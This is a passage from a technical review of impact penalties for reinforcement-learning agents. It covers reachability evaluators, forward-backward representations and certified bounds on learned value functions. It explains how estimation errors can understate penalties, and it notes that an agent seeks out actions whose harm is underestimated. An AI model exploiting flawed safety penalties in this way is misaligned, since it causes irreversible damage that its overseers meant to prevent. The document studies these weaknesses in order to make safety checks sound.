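- a quarter are states from any episode on the same map, which can pair an agent that took the sword first with a state in which it had only the shield;
- a quarter are targets that the generator proposes, which may include impossible ones.

Targets taken from other episodes are states the agent has visited, so they can't include impossible states. Generated targets can include both visited and impossible states, but the generator isn't guaranteed to produce either.

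### Errors with and without the evaluator

Zhao and colleagues tested two agents that plan through intermediate targets. Skipper builds a network of candidate targets and looks for a good path through it. LEAP searches for a single sequence of targets, so one impossible target spoils the whole plan. A second world, RandDistShift, has lava and a goal but no sword or shield, so its only unreachable targets are impossible ones.

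Each Skipper run in SwordShieldMonster used 50 training maps of 12 by 12 cells and 1.5 million steps, and the results are averages over 20 runs. About 3 per cent of the generator's proposals were impossible states, and about 5 per cent were real states that the agent could not reach from where it was. To measure the estimator's errors separately, Zhao and colleagues used dynamic programming to compute the true distances under the agent's current policy.

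Errors were significantly lower with the evaluator for both kinds of unreachable target and for distant reachable targets. Skipper chose unreachable targets less often and succeeded more often on new maps. Zhao and colleagues plot the errors over the course of training but do not state a percentage reduction.

They also compared training mixtures. All of them included targets from the same episode.

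| Agent and world | Added targets with the best results on new maps |
|---|---|
| Skipper, SwordShieldMonster | From other episodes |
| LEAP, SwordShieldMonster | Generated |
| Skipper, RandDistShift | Generated |

Adding targets from other episodes mainly reduced errors on real but unreachable states, while adding generated targets mainly reduced errors on impossible ones. Generated targets seemed to worsen Skipper's estimates for reachable states in SwordShieldMonster, although they improved LEAP's. LEAP failed so often on the 12-by-12 maps that Zhao and colleagues had to use 8-by-8 maps for it.

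A third agent, Dyna, learns partly from imagined next states. It ignored any imagined state that the evaluator gave less than a 5 per cent chance of being reachable in one step, which significantly improved its performance on the training maps.

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) reports the same experiments in more detail. The generator proposed far fewer unreachable targets when it was trained on later states from the same episode than on states from the whole episode or the whole memory, but no method eliminated them. In another test, each target covered a cell and its neighbours, so reaching any of up to five states counted as success. The evaluator's errors still fell for all three classes. This is useful for impact penalties, because a target such as "vase intact" also covers many states. The main limitations Zhao names are that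 the experiments used only gridworlds and a small range of agents. There is an evaluator for Dreamer, an agent that can learn from images, but Zhao lacked the computing power to produce results with it.

### What the error does to a penalty

None of these studies computes an impact penalty, but overestimating the reachability of an unreachable target can make the penalty too small. Suppose the agent has just broken a vase. The true reachability of "vase intact" is 0.9 from the baseline and 0 from the current state, so the true loss is 0.9. If the network estimates 0.9 for the baseline but 0.4 for the current state, the measured loss is only 0.5.

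If this were the only target, the penalty had a weight of 1, and the shortcut through the vase were worth 0.6, the agent should avoid the vase, because 0.6 − 0.9 is negative. With the measured loss of 0.5, the agent would gain 0.1 by breaking the vase. Averaging over targets does not remove the error. If half of all targets need the vase intact and have these same values, and the other half lose nothing, the measured penalty is 0.25 instead of 0.45, so a verifier with a limit of 0.3 would wrongly approve the action.

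A larger penalty weight can fully compensate only if all losses shrink in the same proportion. If the estimate after some other accident is 0.9 or higher, the measured loss is 0, and the penalty for that accident stays at 0 whatever the weight.

When the agent can no longer reach a target, the correct value is 0, so a network with outputs between 0 and 1 can only err upwards, and these errors can't cancel out across targets. As with sampled targets, the agent also seeks out actions whose penalty is understated. By the time anyone discovers the mistake, the damage is irreversible. An agent that avoids vases during training never sees states in which they are broken, so it may never get the data that would correct the estimate.

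The measured loss can also be too large, either because the baseline estimate is too high or because the estimate for the current state is too low. The current estimate can be too low if, for example, training episodes were short and the network has learned little about distant targets. If a target was already out of reach, both true values are 0, but estimates of 0.4 for the baseline and 0.1 for the current state would produce a loss of 0.3. Impossible states on the list of targets can cause the same error. The agent then gives up reward to avoid harmless actions, but a designer can notice that it refuses to do its task and correct it before anything breaks.

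An estimate that is too low can also be dangerous. If the network gave 0.5 for the baseline and the correct 0 for the current state, the measured loss would again be 0.5 instead of 0.9. Errors are dangerous when they make the value too high after the action or too low before it.

### How far negative examples help

The experiments give good reason to think that training on unreachable targets could reduce these errors. Pairing current states with states from other episodes takes little extra work and produces the examples needed for an impact penalty, provided that the agent sometimes breaks a vase in training, which does no harm in a simulator.

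The examples may still be rare. If 1 per cent of the stored states have a broken vase, about 1 per cent of random pairs go from a broken vase to an intact one. If a quarter of the training data comes from other episodes, as in Zhao and colleagues' mixture, useful pairs from that source make up only about one in 400 of all training examples. A designer who knows which changes are irreversible could select these pairs, but an impact penalty is supposed to work without that knowledge.

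The evaluator itself would need changes before a penalty could use it. Its last output combines targets 16 or more steps away with targets that the agent can never reach. A planning agent can tolerate this, because it can reject a distant target and choose a nearer one. A penalty needs a value for every target, and at γ = 0.99 neither obvious choice works:

- If the last output counts as 0, a harmless step that takes the agent from 15 to 16 steps away from a target produces a loss of 0.86. The true loss is 0.009.
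- If it counts as γ^16, or 0.85, the broken vase produces a loss of only 0.05, because the network treats an intact vase as 16 steps away.

Extending the range until γ^T falls below 0.01 would take about 460 outputs, and an unreachable target's probability could then need 459 rounds to reach the last output. Most of the speed advantage over ordinary discounted updates comes from keeping the range short.

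The evaluator also measures what the agent's current policy would achieve, while relative reachability uses the best possible policy. Even a perfect evaluator would therefore fail to detect that a target had become unreachable if the agent hadn't yet learned to reach it.

The reduction in errors has been measured but not proved. Zhao and colleagues compared estimates with exact distances in two families of small gridworlds and averaged the differences. Zhao's thesis shows that removing the unreachable states from a set of targets doesn't change the chance of reaching the set, but this doesn't bound the network's error at any state. An average error of 0.02 could come from an error of 0.4 on one pair in twenty, and those could be the pairs in which the vase is broken. Ruling this out would require checking every state.

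## Forward-backward representations: one network for every reward

A goal-conditioned network estimates how well the agent can reach a target, but AUP needs optimal values for whole reward functions. In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, Touati and Ollivier (2021) train a pair of neural networks on records of an agent's movements, without any rewards. A short calculation then estimates the optimal Q-function for any reward function. One such pair could in principle replace AUP's thirty auxiliary networks.

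### Counting future visits

The successor measure of a policy π is the expected discounted number of times the agent will take action a′ in state s′, if it first takes action a in state s and then follows π:

M^π(s, a, s′, a′) = Σ_{t≥0} γ^t · P(s_t = s′ and a_t = a′).

This is the matrix G of visit counts from the section on stochastic models, with a row and a column for each state-action pair instead of each state. Multiplying the counts by the rewards gives the policy's Q-function:

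Q^π_r(s, a) = Σ_{s′,a′} M^π(s, a, s′, a′) · r(s′, a′).

For example, an agent in a hall can stay there, enter the left room or enter the right room, and it can never leave a room. With γ = 0.9, an agent that stays in the hall for one step and then follows the policy "go left" spends 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 discounted steps in the hall and 8.1 in the left room. A reward of 1 per step in the left room therefore gives a value of 8.1.

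The best policy depends on the reward, so AUP needs the successor measures of many policies. A forward-backward representation labels each policy with a list z of d numbers and factorises all the measures together:

M^{π_z}(s, a, s′, a′) = F(s, a, z) · B(s′, a′) · ρ(s′, a′).

F and B each output a vector of d numbers, and the first dot is the dot product of the two. The forward network F describes where the agent will go under policy π_z. The backward network B describes (s′, a′) as a destination and is the same for every policy. ρ is the share of the training data made up of (s′, a′). π_z takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z.

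### From a reward to its Q-function

For a new reward r, the program needs no further training:

1. It takes a sample of state-action pairs from the training data and computes the reward of each.
2. It multiplies each reward by the output of B for that pair and averages the results. The average is z_r.
3. For any state and action, it runs F with z_r as an input. The estimated optimal Q-value is F(s, a, z_r) · z_r.
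4. If it needs a policy as well, it chooses the action with the highest estimate.

This works because multiplying the factorised measure by the rewards and summing gives F(s, a, z) · z_r, which is the Q-function of any policy π_z under r. When z = z_r, the policy chooses the action that maximises this quantity. It therefore always takes the best action according to its own Q-function, and any policy that does so is optimal.

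The hall and its two rooms have an exact representation if rewards depend only on the state. The list z contains the rewards of the hall, the left room and the right room, in that order. F contains the discounted visits to each state when the agent takes a given first action and then follows the best policy for those rewards. If z is (0, 1, 0) and the agent first stays in the hall for one step, F is (1.9, 8.1, 0), and the dot product of F and z is 8.1. If z is (0, 0, 1), the best policy goes right instead, so F becomes (1.9, 0, 8.1).

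Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the z of a weighted sum of rewards is the weighted sum of their z's. Optimal values don't combine this way. If both rooms give a reward of 1, the value of staying is still 8.1, not 16.2, because the agent can enter only one of them. F handles this by taking z as an input.

Each training update uses one observed step from s to the next state, one unrelated pair (s′, a′) from memory, and a random z. The program moves F(s, a, z) · B(s′, a′) towards γ times the same product with F evaluated at the next state and the action π_z takes there. It also raises F(s, a, z) · B(s, a), since the agent is visiting that pair now. Every step therefore provides information, even if it reaches no goal.

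### What AUP would save

Forward-backward training is off-policy, so every policy can learn from the same steps, whereas training thirty separate networks in SafeLife would take 30 million steps. After one forward-backward training run, finding z for each auxiliary reward takes one average over the stored steps, and computing each Q-value then takes one dot product. With 100,000 stored steps, 50 dimensions and 30 rewards, the averages take 150 million multiply-adds in total, once B has been computed for each step.

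The saving is in training. When the agent acts, it must still run F once per reward, because each reward has its own z.

Many programs rescale z to a fixed length before passing it to F. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, usually places z on a sphere of radius √d. Rescaling is harmless for choosing actions, but it would put AUP penalties on the wrong scale. A program can avoid this by passing the rescaled z to F and using the original z in the dot product.

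The program could use the same networks to compute relative reachability by dividing each indicator reward's value by that reward's value at the target, as in the first section. But with 10,000 targets, it would have to run F 10,000 times for each state in the comparison.

### How small the error must be

Touati and Ollivier prove that an exact representation exists in any finite world if d is at least the number of state-action pairs. They also give a guarantee for approximate ones. Suppose that, for every starting pair (s, a) and for the z of the reward in question,

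average over (s′, a′) of |F(s, a, z) · B(s′, a′) − M^{π_z}(s, a, s′, a′)/ρ(s′, a′)| ≤ ε,

where the average weights each pair by its share of the training data. If no reward is larger than 1 in absolute value, the policy's value falls short of the optimum by at most 3ε/(1 − γ), and every estimated Q-value is within 2ε/(1 − γ) of the true optimal one.

The error therefore has to be small only on average over destinations, but for every starting pair. Training, however, minimises the average over both destinations and starting pairs. If 1 per cent of the training data come from after a vase has broken, an error of 1 in those states adds only 0.01 to the average. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also warns that training on a fixed dataset can produce extrapolation errors outside the data, where nothing corrects them.

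AUP with thirty rewards needs Q-values accurate to 0.0017, as calculated earlier. At γ = 0.996, the guarantee provides this accuracy only if ε is below 0.0000033. The networks approximate a quantity that averages 250, so their error would have to be below one part in 75 million.

A lower bound on the optimal Q-value is much easier to get than an upper bound. The estimate F(s, a, z) · z differs from the value of the policy π_z by at most ε, so subtracting ε gives a sound lower bound. The upper bound has to allow for policies better than π_z, so we must add as much as 500ε at γ = 0.996. Both bounds require knowing ε, but Touati and Ollivier note that their training procedure doesn't give the value of the loss it is meant to minimise.

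The experiments measured how well the agents acted. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, an agent learned to reach 148 positions on the screen while avoiding monsters. With about 100 dimensions, it did as well as a goal-conditioned agent trained with hindsight relabelling, even though the states were stacks of screen images. In a small maze, an agent with 25 dimensions often stopped right next to its goal, because so few dimensions blur the differences between neighbouring cells.

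Good behaviour is again weak evidence of accurate values. Touati and Ollivier show that on a ring of cells, two dimensions are enough to give an optimal policy for reaching each cell. In their construction, F(s, a, z) · z is the cosine of the angle between the agent's next cell and the goal. The agent always takes the shorter way round, but the output is 0 when the next cell is a quarter of the way round from the goal and −1 when it is opposite the goal. On a ring of 12 cells with γ = 0.99, the true reachability values at those distances are 0.97 and 0.94.

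### One dimension for every state and action

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs, so the large dimension in Touati and Ollivier's existence theorem is necessary as well as sufficient.

The argument depends on rank, the number of linearly independent columns in a matrix. For a fixed policy with transition matrix P, the successor measure is the inverse of I − γP, so it has full rank, while the product of F and B has rank at most d. A policy's Q-function determines the reward function, since r = Q − γPQ. If d is smaller than the number of reward values to recover, B must give the same z to two different reward functions, and the program then gives both the same Q-function.

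Zheng and colleagues use the hall and two rooms as their test world. Each of its three states has three actions, even though the actions make no difference inside the rooms. An exact representation therefore needs nine dimensions. If rewards depend only on the state, B can describe states alone, and three dimensions are enough.

With two dimensions, the program has to give some different rewards the same z. Suppose z contains the hall's reward and the sum of the two rooms' rewards. The rewards (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) then have the same z, but they require different Q-values.

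| First action from the hall | True value if the left room pays 1 | True value if the right room pays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay (the no-op) | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Enter the left room | 9 | 0 |
| Penalty term for entering the left room | 0.9 | 8.1 |

The program can output only one penalty term for both rewards, so it is off by at least 3.6 for at least one of them. Under the first reward, the agent has only moved to where the reward is, but under the second it has lost the reward permanently.

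Zheng and colleagues conclude that with too few dimensions, some rewards have arbitrarily large errors in their optimal values. More precisely, for any fixed networks and any number c, there is a reward whose largest error is at least c. They prove this using a nonzero reward whose z is 0, such as (0, 1, −1) in the example, for which the program estimates every Q-value as 0. Multiplying that reward by 100 raises the true value of entering the left room from 9 to 900, but the estimate stays at 0. The error can be arbitrarily large because the theorem doesn't limit the size of the reward.

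AUP's auxiliary rewards usually lie between 0 and 1, so if the program clips its estimates to the possible range, no error can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at γ = 0.996. The theorem doesn't imply that a particular set of auxiliary rewards will have large errors. The size of the errors depends on how well B represents those rewards. Touati and Ollivier show that if F is trained as well as possible for a given B, the resulting policy is optimal for the closest reward that is a weighted sum of B's outputs. If that reward differs from the real one by at most δ anywhere, the Q-values are off by at most δ/(1 − γ), as with successor features.

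Forward-backward representations would approximate the random rewards from the AUP gridworlds as poorly as successor features do. With 10,000 equally common states and 100 dimensions, the closest substitute captures on average about 1 per cent of such a reward's variance. The substitute would therefore vary about a tenth as much from state to state as the real reward. A nearly constant reward produces almost no penalty, because the agent collects about the same amount whatever it does.

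Adding dimensions until the representation is exact would defeat its purpose. With 10,000 states and 5 actions, B would need 50,000 numbers for each of 50,000 state-action pairs, or 2.5 billion in total, and F would need another 2.5 billion for each z. A plain table of Q-values for thirty auxiliary rewards has 1.5 million entries.

### Why training may not settle

Even with enough dimensions, training may not find an exact representation. For a fixed policy, each full update of the successor measure shrinks the distance between any two candidate tables by at least a factor of γ, so repeated updates lead to the same answer wherever they start. Zheng and colleagues prove that forward-backward updates lack this property, because the policy depends on F, and the updates change F.

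In their proof, Zheng and colleagues compare two pairs of networks with the same product F · B but different policies. The simplest case reverses the sign of every number in F and B. The product stays the same, but the policy now chooses the action with the lowest F · z instead of the highest. Two identical products can therefore differ after an update, which means the update has increased the distance between them. The usual proof of convergence then doesn't apply, but this doesn't show that training fails, and they leave open whether it converges.

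In the three-state world, the networks had all nine dimensions and trained on exactly computed successor measures. After 100,000 training steps, the squared errors over all 81 entries still added up to about 0.04, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.02 on entries that run up to 9. The problem persisted with other learning rates, policy settings and network designs, and in a different world with five states.

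An error of that size may matter little to an agent that only chooses between three actions, but it is too large for a useful guarantee. Zheng and colleagues scale the successor measure by 1 − γ, so in Touati and Ollivier's units the typical error is about 0.2. If every starting pair had that error, their bound would allow the Q-values to be wrong by more than 4 on a scale of 10.

### A fixed policy in place of the best one

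Zheng and colleagues propose a simpler method, one-step forward-backward learning. F no longer takes z as an input, and F and B represent the successor measure of the fixed policy that collected the training data, so the target no longer changes during training. For a new reward, F(s, a) · z estimates the value of taking action a and then following the data-collecting policy. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, which is one step of improvement on that policy.

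In the three-state world, the one-step method's errors fell below 0.0000001 within 40,000 steps. Zheng and colleagues describe them as 100,000 times smaller than the original method's, but each method's error is its distance from a different target. The original method has to fit the best policy for every reward, while the one-step method fits a single table for an agent that acts at random.

They also compared the methods on ten sets of simulated robot tasks, such as walking, navigating a maze and moving a cube. They measured zero-shot performance, which is performance on a new reward without further training. The one-step method improved it by 24 per cent on average according to the paper's abstract, and by a factor of 1.4 according to its table of results.

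| Tasks | Original method | One-step method |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 246 | 645 |
| Running robot (cheetah) | 271 | 378 |
| Two-legged walker | 400 | 379 |
| Large maze, success rate | 25% | 30% |
| Maze with teleporters, success rate | 16% | 11% |

It did better on eight of the ten sets, but the gains were uneven, and more dimensions didn't consistently help. In both methods, Zheng and colleagues reweight the rewards to emphasise high ones before computing z. This is reasonable for choosing a policy, but an AUP program would have to leave the reweighting out, because it makes F · z estimate the value of a different reward.

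The more serious problem for AUP is that even an exact one-step representation gives the value of the data-collecting policy, which is only a lower bound on the optimal value. This can be very misleading. In the hall, for example, suppose the left room gives a reward of 1 per step and the training data come from an agent that acts at random.

| First action from the hall | Optimal value | Value under the random policy | True penalty term | One-step penalty term |
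|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay (the no-op) | 8.1 | 3.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Enter the left room | 9 | 9 | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| Enter the right room | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 3.9 |

Staying has a low value under the random policy because the agent may later wander into the wrong room. The program therefore penalises the harmless move more than the irreversible loss, even though every number in the third column is exact. Data from a better policy would reduce this error for one reward, but no single policy is best for every reward.

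### When the rewards are known in advance

No published impact penalty appears to use a forward-backward representation. One reason may be that AUP needs it less than the number of auxiliary rewards suggests. Forward-backward representations prepare an agent for rewards that nobody has specified yet, while an AUP designer chooses the auxiliary rewards before training. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) argues that if the distribution of future rewards is known, the features should be optimised for it, and that there is no reason to expect forward-backward features to be the best.

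A designer could still adapt the method. Touati and Ollivier reduced the number of dimensions needed by letting B describe only the part of the state that matters to the rewards, which in Ms. Pac-Man was the agent's position. Chen and colleagues adapted the method to problems with several known rewards whose relative weights may change. The original version did poorly, probably because random values of z rarely resemble those of the known rewards. They instead computed z from the known rewards on small random batches of data, which kept training close to those rewards while still providing some variety. With this and two other changes, their agent outperformed existing methods for such problems. An AUP designer could do the same with thirty auxiliary rewards, and could later add or replace similar rewards without starting again.

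The closest existing application is *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), which uses successor representations to estimate a person's empowerment, or control over the future. In a gridworld, an AI assistant moves blocks out of the way of a simulated human trying to reach a goal. On the harder versions, this assistant earned much more reward than one using an earlier empowerment method, which did worse than acting at random. But Krakovna and colleagues rejected empowerment as an impact measure because gains in control can offset losses and so hide them.

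## Turning a learned value function into a proven bound

Goal-conditioned and forward-backward networks can estimate values for every goal or every reward, but their training doesn't show how far any estimate is from the true value. If the designer has an explicit model, a program can check a network's outputs against it and turn them into sound bounds. Checking takes much less computation than solving, but it must cover every state, because the errors that matter most to a penalty may be in states that the training data seldom include.

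### From one Q-function to the penalty

Suppose AUP uses a learned Q-function for one auxiliary reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.996, the true values can be as high as 250. If every estimate is accurate to within 1 per cent of that range, each can still be wrong by up to 2.5. The penalty subtracts one estimate from another, so the difference can be wrong by up to twice as much, or 5.

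Suppose the true value is 200 after doing nothing and 196 after some action.

| Error after doing nothing | Error after the action | Measured change |
|---|---|---|
| +2.5 | +2.5 | 4 (correct) |
| +2.5 | −2.5 | 9 |
| −2.5 | +2.5 | 1, and it looks like a gain |

A move the agent can undo in one more step changes the true value by at most 1, so in the last row, a loss four times as large looks no worse than an ordinary step.

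Dividing the penalty by the total of the values for doing nothing doesn't help, because it shrinks the errors by the same factor. If all thirty auxiliary rewards lose 4 points out of 200, the scaled penalty is 120/6,000 = 0.02, and the errors can add or remove up to 150/6,000 = 0.025. Relative reachability is an average, so an error of 0.01 in every value changes it by at most 0.02, but networks can make much larger errors on targets the agent can no longer reach.

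### What a small residual proves

Write TV for the function that results from one Bellman update of V, which is one sweep of value iteration:

(TV)(x) = max over a of [r(x, a) + γ · Σ_z p(z | x, a) V(z)].

The optimal value function V* is the only one this update leaves unchanged. The residual at a state is the amount by which the update changes V there, which a program can compute without knowing V*.

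Suppose the residual is at most d at every state, and let m be the largest difference between V and V*. The update averages over next states, takes a maximum and multiplies by γ. Two functions that differ by at most m therefore differ by at most γm afterwards. The distance from V to V* is no more than the distance from V to TV plus the distance from TV to V*, so

m ≤ d + γm, and therefore m ≤ d/(1 − γ).

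At γ = 0.996, the error can be 250 times the residual. AUP with thirty rewards needs values accurate to 0.0017, so the residual would have to be below 0.0000067 at every state.

No general formula gives a tighter bound, because a V that is too high by 2.5 everywhere has a residual of only 0.01 at γ = 0.996. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for the value of a fixed policy. If the largest residual is C, the largest error is between C/(1 + γ) and C/(1 − γ), and both extremes can occur. At γ = 0.99, a largest residual of 1 could mean a largest error as small as about 0.5 or as large as 100.

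An error that is the same in every state would cancel out in a penalty. But suppose the values are 2.5 too high while a vase is intact and 2.5 too low once it has broken. If the best action in each intact state leaves the vase intact, the residual is only 0.01 in every state, but the penalty term for breaking the vase is wrong by 5.

### Why a small average residual proves nothing

Training reduces the average residual on sampled data, but the bound requires the largest residual over all states, which can be much larger. Suppose an agent has broken a vase and is now in a corridor of 100 cells, where it can step left, step right or stay. The target is a state with the vase intact, so its true reachability is 0 from every cell. A network instead outputs 1 for the cell at the left end and 0.99^k for the cell k steps from it.

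With γ = 0.99, these outputs pass the Bellman test in 99 of the 100 cells, where each output is exactly 0.99 times that of the cell to its left. Only the end cell fails, because the agent's best option there is to stay, which gives 0.99 instead of 1. The largest residual is therefore 0.01, which gives a correct error bound of 1. Using the average residual of 0.0001 in the formula would suggest an error of at most 0.01, but the actual errors range from 0.37 to 1.

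If the data contain no step that starts in the end cell, every residual in the data is zero. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the data omit a step that the policy would take. Their smallest example has two states and no rewards, so all true values are 0. If the data contain only the step from the first state to the second, a network can assign any value C to the first state and C/γ to the second, and the residual on the data is still zero.

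They also show that, for a fixed policy, the error at a state equals 1/(1 − γ) times the average residual over the states the policy visits from there, weighted by discounted time. In the corridor, a policy that walks to the left end and stays there spends most of its time in the one bad cell, but an average over data from the rest of the world would give that cell almost no weight.

The same thing happens in practice. Fujimoto and colleagues trained networks to predict the value of expert policies for simulated robots. One method minimised the squared residual directly, and the other, fitted Q-evaluation, trained the network towards Bellman updates of an earlier copy of itself. The table shows results with the noisiest training data, with the value error given as a fraction of the average true value.

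| Robot | Method | Mean squared residual | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | Minimise the residual | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Cheetah | Fitted Q-evaluation | 144 | 0.25 |
| Humanoid | Minimise the residual | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Humanoid | Fitted Q-evaluation | 484 | 0.10 |

For the humanoid, one method had nearly 7,000 times the squared residual of the other but less than a sixth of its value error. Selecting the network with the lower residual would therefore have given a designer the less accurate one.

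### Two inequalities that prove a bound

A certificate replaces the single number d with an inequality at each state:

- if U(x) ≥ (TU)(x) at every state x, then U is an upper bound on V*;
- if L(x) ≤ (TL)(x) at every state x, then L is a lower bound on V*.

The proof works because raising a successor's value never lowers the result of an update. If U is at least TU in every state, then TU is at least T(TU) in every state, and so on. Repeated updates therefore never raise any state's value, and they converge to V*, so U is at least V* in every state. The same argument with the inequalities reversed shows that L is at most V* in every state.

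In the earlier example, an agent stands at the edge of a pit and a jump succeeds one time in ten. Suppose the target is the far side, γ = 0.99, and the proposed upper bound is 0.1 at the edge, 0 in the pit and 1 at the target. At the edge, jumping gives 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099, and standing still also gives 0.099. Neither exceeds 0.1, and the other two states pass the same check, so the bound is proved. The proof holds whether the proposed bound came from an algorithm, a neural network or a guess.

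Without discounting, the lower-bound test is no longer enough. Suppose someone proposes a lower bound of 0.7 at the edge. Standing still preserves that value, so the inequality holds, but the true probability of reaching the target is 0.1. Chatterjee and colleagues prevent this by adding a ranking function, which gives each state a number of steps to the target, counting only actions that preserve the claimed value. Every state with a positive lower bound must have a finite number. At the edge, the only action that preserves 0.7 is standing still, which never gets closer to the target, so the checker rejects the claim. A claim of 0.1 passes because jumping preserves it and can reach the target in one step.

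*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) shows that a value function V can itself serve as this kind of proof of progress. The agent receives a reward of 1 in the target and stays there once it arrives. If its policy is certain to reach the target within a bounded expected time, then W = 1/(1 − γ) − V, where γ is the discount factor, falls on average at every step until the agent arrives. For example, if each attempt to reach the target succeeds half the time and otherwise changes nothing, then at γ = 0.99, W is 1.98 before an attempt and 0.99 on average after it.

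This test can pass even when the learned values are inaccurate. If a learned V is 0.5 too high at the start and 0.5 too low at the target, W still falls from 1.48 to an average of 0.99. Such a W proves that the policy reaches the target with probability 1, and hence that the target's undiscounted loss is zero. The proof doesn't cover targets the agent can reach only some of the time. Abate and colleagues tested their certificates on a finite gridworld, using value functions they computed from the model rather than learned.

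### Shifting a learned guess

A network's outputs will rarely satisfy either inequality as they are, but with discounting a program can always shift them until they do. One sweep finds the largest increase d⁺ and the largest decrease d⁻ that the update makes at any state, counting each as zero if there is none. Then

U = V + d⁺/(1 − γ) and L = V − d⁻/(1 − γ)

are sound bounds. To check the first, write c for the shift. Adding c to every value adds γc to every updated value, so TU = TV + γc ≤ V + d⁺ + γc = V + c = U. For reachability, the program first sets the target's own value to 1, and afterwards it can clip both bounds to the range from 0 to 1.

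Suppose the network from the section on unreachable targets gives 0.4 in every broken-vase state, although the agent can't reach the target from any of them. In every other state it gives the correct value, which is higher. At γ = 0.99, the update lowers 0.4 to 0.396, so d⁻ is 0.004, d⁺ is zero, and the lower bound has to be 0.4 below the network's value in every state.

| | Baseline, vase intact | Current state, vase broken |
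|---|---|---|
| True reachability | 0.9 | 0 |
| Network | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Lower bound | 0.5 | 0 |
| Upper bound | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The network estimates the loss at 0.5. The interval rule gives bounds of 0.1 and 0.9, which include the true loss of 0.9. A verifier with a limit of 0.6 would have wrongly approved the action based on the network's estimate alone. With the bounds, it doesn't approve the action because the loss could be as high as 0.9, but it also can't prove that the loss is over the limit.

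The shift is wasteful because the worst state determines the bound for every state, including those where the network was exact. Methods for continuous systems have the same problem. *ConDR* (2026) notes that earlier error bounds enlarge the set of dangerous states by the size of the worst violation. It instead trains the network towards a one-sided inequality, so that the remaining errors tend to be on the safe side.

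An explicit model allows a simpler repair for false reachability. A backward search from the target takes about as long as one sweep and finds every state that has a route to the target. The program then sets the values of all other states to 0. In the example, this removes the whole error and makes both bounds exact. The search removes the errors that hide permanent damage, but it can't correct a network that gives 0.4 where the true value is 0.1.

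Further sweeps also help, because updating a valid bound gives another valid bound that is at least as tight.

### How much work checking saves

One sweep computes the residuals and gives both bounds, so checking a learned value function takes one sweep per target. Solving for the values to within 0.01 at γ = 0.99 takes about 460 sweeps per target. The table uses the same stochastic model as before and assumes a billion multiply-adds per second.

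| | 10,000 states | 1,000,000 states |
|---|---|---|
| Solving for every target | 11.5 minutes | 80 days |
| Checking a guess for every target | 1.5 seconds | 4.2 hours |

The number of targets is the same in both rows. Checking makes each one cheaper but doesn't remove any of them.

Producing the guess also takes computation, because a network has to supply a value for every pair of states. If a dot product of two five-number lists is enough, as in the Sokoban network, this takes less computation than the sweep. But a network with a final layer of 1,024 units and an output for each of five actions needs 5,120 multiply-adds per pair, while solving from scratch needs 6,900, so most of the saving would disappear. However, graphics processors handle a network's regular arithmetic much faster than a sweep's.

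The guess must also be accurate to be as useful as the table suggests. If it is off by up to 0.1 somewhere and the designer needs an error of at most 0.01, getting there may take another 229 sweeps, half as many as starting from zero.

For AUP, the designer may not need a network if someone can write down the model, because solving the model is easier. Computing thirty value functions to within 0.0017 at γ = 0.996 takes about 3,000 sweeps each. With a million states, computing all thirty takes 22 minutes.

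### Certificates and verified solvers in use

Chatterjee and colleagues added certificates to Storm, a widely used program for analysing Markov decision processes. They also wrote a separate checker that uses exact fractions instead of rounded numbers, and proved it correct in a proof assistant. On 447 benchmark problems, with a limit of 15 minutes each, their two main methods together solved and certified 396. The upper and lower bounds differed by at most one part in a million at every state.

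Interval iteration produces certificates automatically if its arithmetic is exact. In floating-point arithmetic, a tiny rounding error can break an inequality that holds only narrowly, and the standard version produced many invalid certificates. Rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up helped, as did mixing each new value with a little of the old one. A program that shifts a learned guess can avoid the problem more easily by shifting it slightly further than necessary. At γ = 0.99, an extra shift of 0.000001 leaves a margin of 0.00000001 at every state, far larger than the rounding error in one update.

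The alternative to a verified checker is a verified solver. The table compares the checker with the interval iteration program from Kohlen and colleagues.

| | Verified checker | Verified solver |
|---|---|---|
| Problem sizes | Up to about 1 million states | 1 million to 100 million states |
| Time per problem | A few seconds at 100,000 states, usually under 30 seconds at 1 million | Under 10 minutes on all 49 problems |
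| Time to find the values | Usually under a minute up to 100,000 states, usually over the limit above 10 million | Included |

Kohlen and colleagues found that their verified solver was as fast as unverified ones, but they point out that a checker lets programmers improve the solver without redoing any proofs. By the same argument, programmers could replace the solver with a neural network, and the checker would reject any outputs that don't satisfy the inequalities.

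These times are for one target or one reward. At 30 seconds each, checking thirty auxiliary rewards in a million-state model would take 15 minutes, a sample of 5,987 targets about 50 hours, and all million targets nearly a year. That is far more than the 4.2 hours the bare arithmetic would take. Chatterjee and colleagues found that reading the input files was a major bottleneck, and a checker built for penalties could reduce this by reading the model once for all targets. Their certificates are for undiscounted values, but a designer can build discounting into the model by making every step end the episode with probability 1 − γ.

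*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) provides certificates for several requirements at once, which may conflict. Relative reachability doesn't need this, because each target has its own policy and a separate certificate for each target is enough.

### Proofs about neural networks

A program can't check continuous states one by one, so *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) uses a solver that treats the state as an unknown. The solver searches for any state and time at which the network's residual exceeds a chosen limit. If it proves that none exists, the limit holds everywhere. If it finds one, the network trains further on nearby points, and the solver searches again.

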